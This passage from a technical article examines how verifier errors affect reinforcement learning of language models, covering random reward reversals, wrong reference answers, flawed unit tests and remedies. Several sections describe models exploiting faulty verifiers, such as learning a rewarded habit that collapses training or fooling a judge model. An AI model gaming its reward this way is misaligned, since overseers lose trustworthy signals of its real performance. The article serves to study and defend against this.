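| Lv and colleagues | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% against 75.9% |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of reference answers wrong | 1.5 points lower |
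| Zhu and Kang | All reference answers wrong | 9.8 points lower |
| Zhang | Original tests, which accept some wrong programs | 0.2 points lower |

The first two rows fit the theory of random errors. Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens to a fraction e of groups, the average signal is 1 − 2e times the original, and this factor is also the value of J. At e = 0.2, the average signal has the same direction as the original and 60% of its strength.

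This tolerance has limits. In the Plesner experiments, a 30% reversal rate lowered the score by about two points, and the 95% interval at 20% included a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the verdicts of individual programs lowered scores more than reversing those of whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual reversals and to 0.891 with group reversals, though only two runs used individual reversals. The difference may arise because isolated errors can rank a wrong program above a correct one in the same group.

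Other random-error results are less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the Lv experiments when 30% of rewards were reversed. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a permanent loss. They also omitted clipping, which limits the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about six points.

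Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, though both accepted over 90% of correct outcomes. The researchers ran each judge only once and don't claim that their results on random errors extend to persistent ones.

Wrong reference answers are a different problem because they reverse the signal on the same questions every time. If the reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer (T = 0) and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference, so J is negative on that question. If 10% of the references are wrong, J pooled over all questions can still be high, even though training pushes the model in the wrong direction on one question in ten.

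Wrong reference answers are easy to learn when they come from the model's own mistakes, because the model is already inclined to give them. When all the references were such mistakes, the model earned 149% more reward in training than with correct references, but its coverage over several attempts fell below the untrained model's. It still gained some accuracy, but no more than from training that rewarded only the answer format, so the gains probably came from learning the format.

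The same study helps explain why earlier work had found wrong labels nearly harmless. Zhu and Kang rechecked a published set of supposedly wrong answers and removed the 16.4% that matched a correct answer. They also tested natural errors in a set of database questions with reference queries. They found and corrected 372 faulty items in a sample of 600. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one.

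The errors in the MBPP tests are also the same every time, yet they did almost no measurable harm. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 tasks, with five seeds for each set of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the model trained on them was 0.20 points behind, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

One likely reason is that these tests still accept correct programs. On most tasks T stays high, and J remains positive unless nearly every wrong program passes too. The wrong programs also had little in common. In the largest group of false acceptances, all 55 programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same errors. No equivalent of "python" earned a reward on every task. The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

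Two other small models gave similar average results. Those experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, so a stronger model on longer tasks might still learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

These results suggest examining the pattern of a verifier's errors as well as their rate. Random reversals largely cancel out. Errors on particular questions do harm when they make J negative on those questions, and the most dangerous errors reward the same habit on every question.

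### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the equation predicts no improvement. The gains mostly disappeared on problems from a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

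Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Or the model may have memorised the benchmark, since it can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Others argue that the effect depends on how strong the model is. Whatever the cause, a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the verifier works, so it is useful to compare the score with that of a run with random rewards.

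### Correcting for known error rates

If we know T and F, we can replace each reward r with (r − F)/J. The average corrected reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect verifier. But dividing by J magnifies the noise, so the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

Group normalisation removes this correction, because subtracting F from every reward and dividing by J doesn't change an answer's normalised reward. Methods for GRPO therefore apply the correction after normalising. Egashira and colleagues say that the version by Cai and colleagues in effect changes the learning rate.

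A second form of this correction needs only the verifier's false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an answer-matching rule. A similar correction for reward models gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

These methods assume that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers equally likely to be accepted. An average error rate doesn't identify which questions have a negative J. When Zhu and Kang made half the references wrong, the correction failed even with the true error rates. Four other improved training methods did no better, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean references.

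### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with an error-free one on some training steps. When they did this on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Once the faulty verifier accepts every answer, the steps that use it have almost no effect, so the model learns mainly from the steps that use the error-free one.

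The same schedule only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Preventing it required using the trusted verifier on every second step, which saves only half of the calls to it. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If the faulty verifier were used alone again, it would still accept almost everything.

Other remedies improve the verifier or its data. The table gives results that Gupta and Joshi collected.

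| Remedy | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks answers that a rule rejects | 2.6 to 2.8 points gained | 6% more time per step; its own false positive rate is unreported |
| A model verifier backs up an answer-matching rule | 2.3 points gained | 25.7% more training time |
| Fine-tuning a judge on replies known to fool it | Prevented all eight collapses seen in two datasets | A new search still found replies it accepted 9% to 31% of the time |
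| Automatic repair of code tasks with exploitable tests | 9 of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60 | Covers only the tasks checked; no training result |

A more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. One verifier was far better than a standard rule at classifying answers but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. Training with a verifier that errs too often can still make the model worse. In one comparison, verifiers that were right 81% of the time or less left the model worse than before training, while verifiers that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

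### Checking before and during a run

Before training, we can use labelled samples to look for patterns in the model's answers that might earn false rewards. For their phrase experiment, Egashira and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 640 questions and measured how common each phrase was and whether it appeared more in right or wrong answers. We can measure the same two things for features of the wrong answers that our verifier accepts. Common features that appear mostly in wrong answers are the most urgent to fix. For unit tests, Zhang found that 16 programs per task from the untrained model were enough to predict where most false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

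This search can miss a habit that only develops later, so we also need a trusted grader to score a sample of answers during training. With the weaker judge in the Plesner experiments, the true score peaked at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own score kept rising. In the arithmetic experiments, F was close to 1 by about step 50. We should therefore start checking within the first few dozen steps and save the model at each check. If the reward rises while the trusted score falls, we should stop, return to the best saved model and fix the error before continuing.
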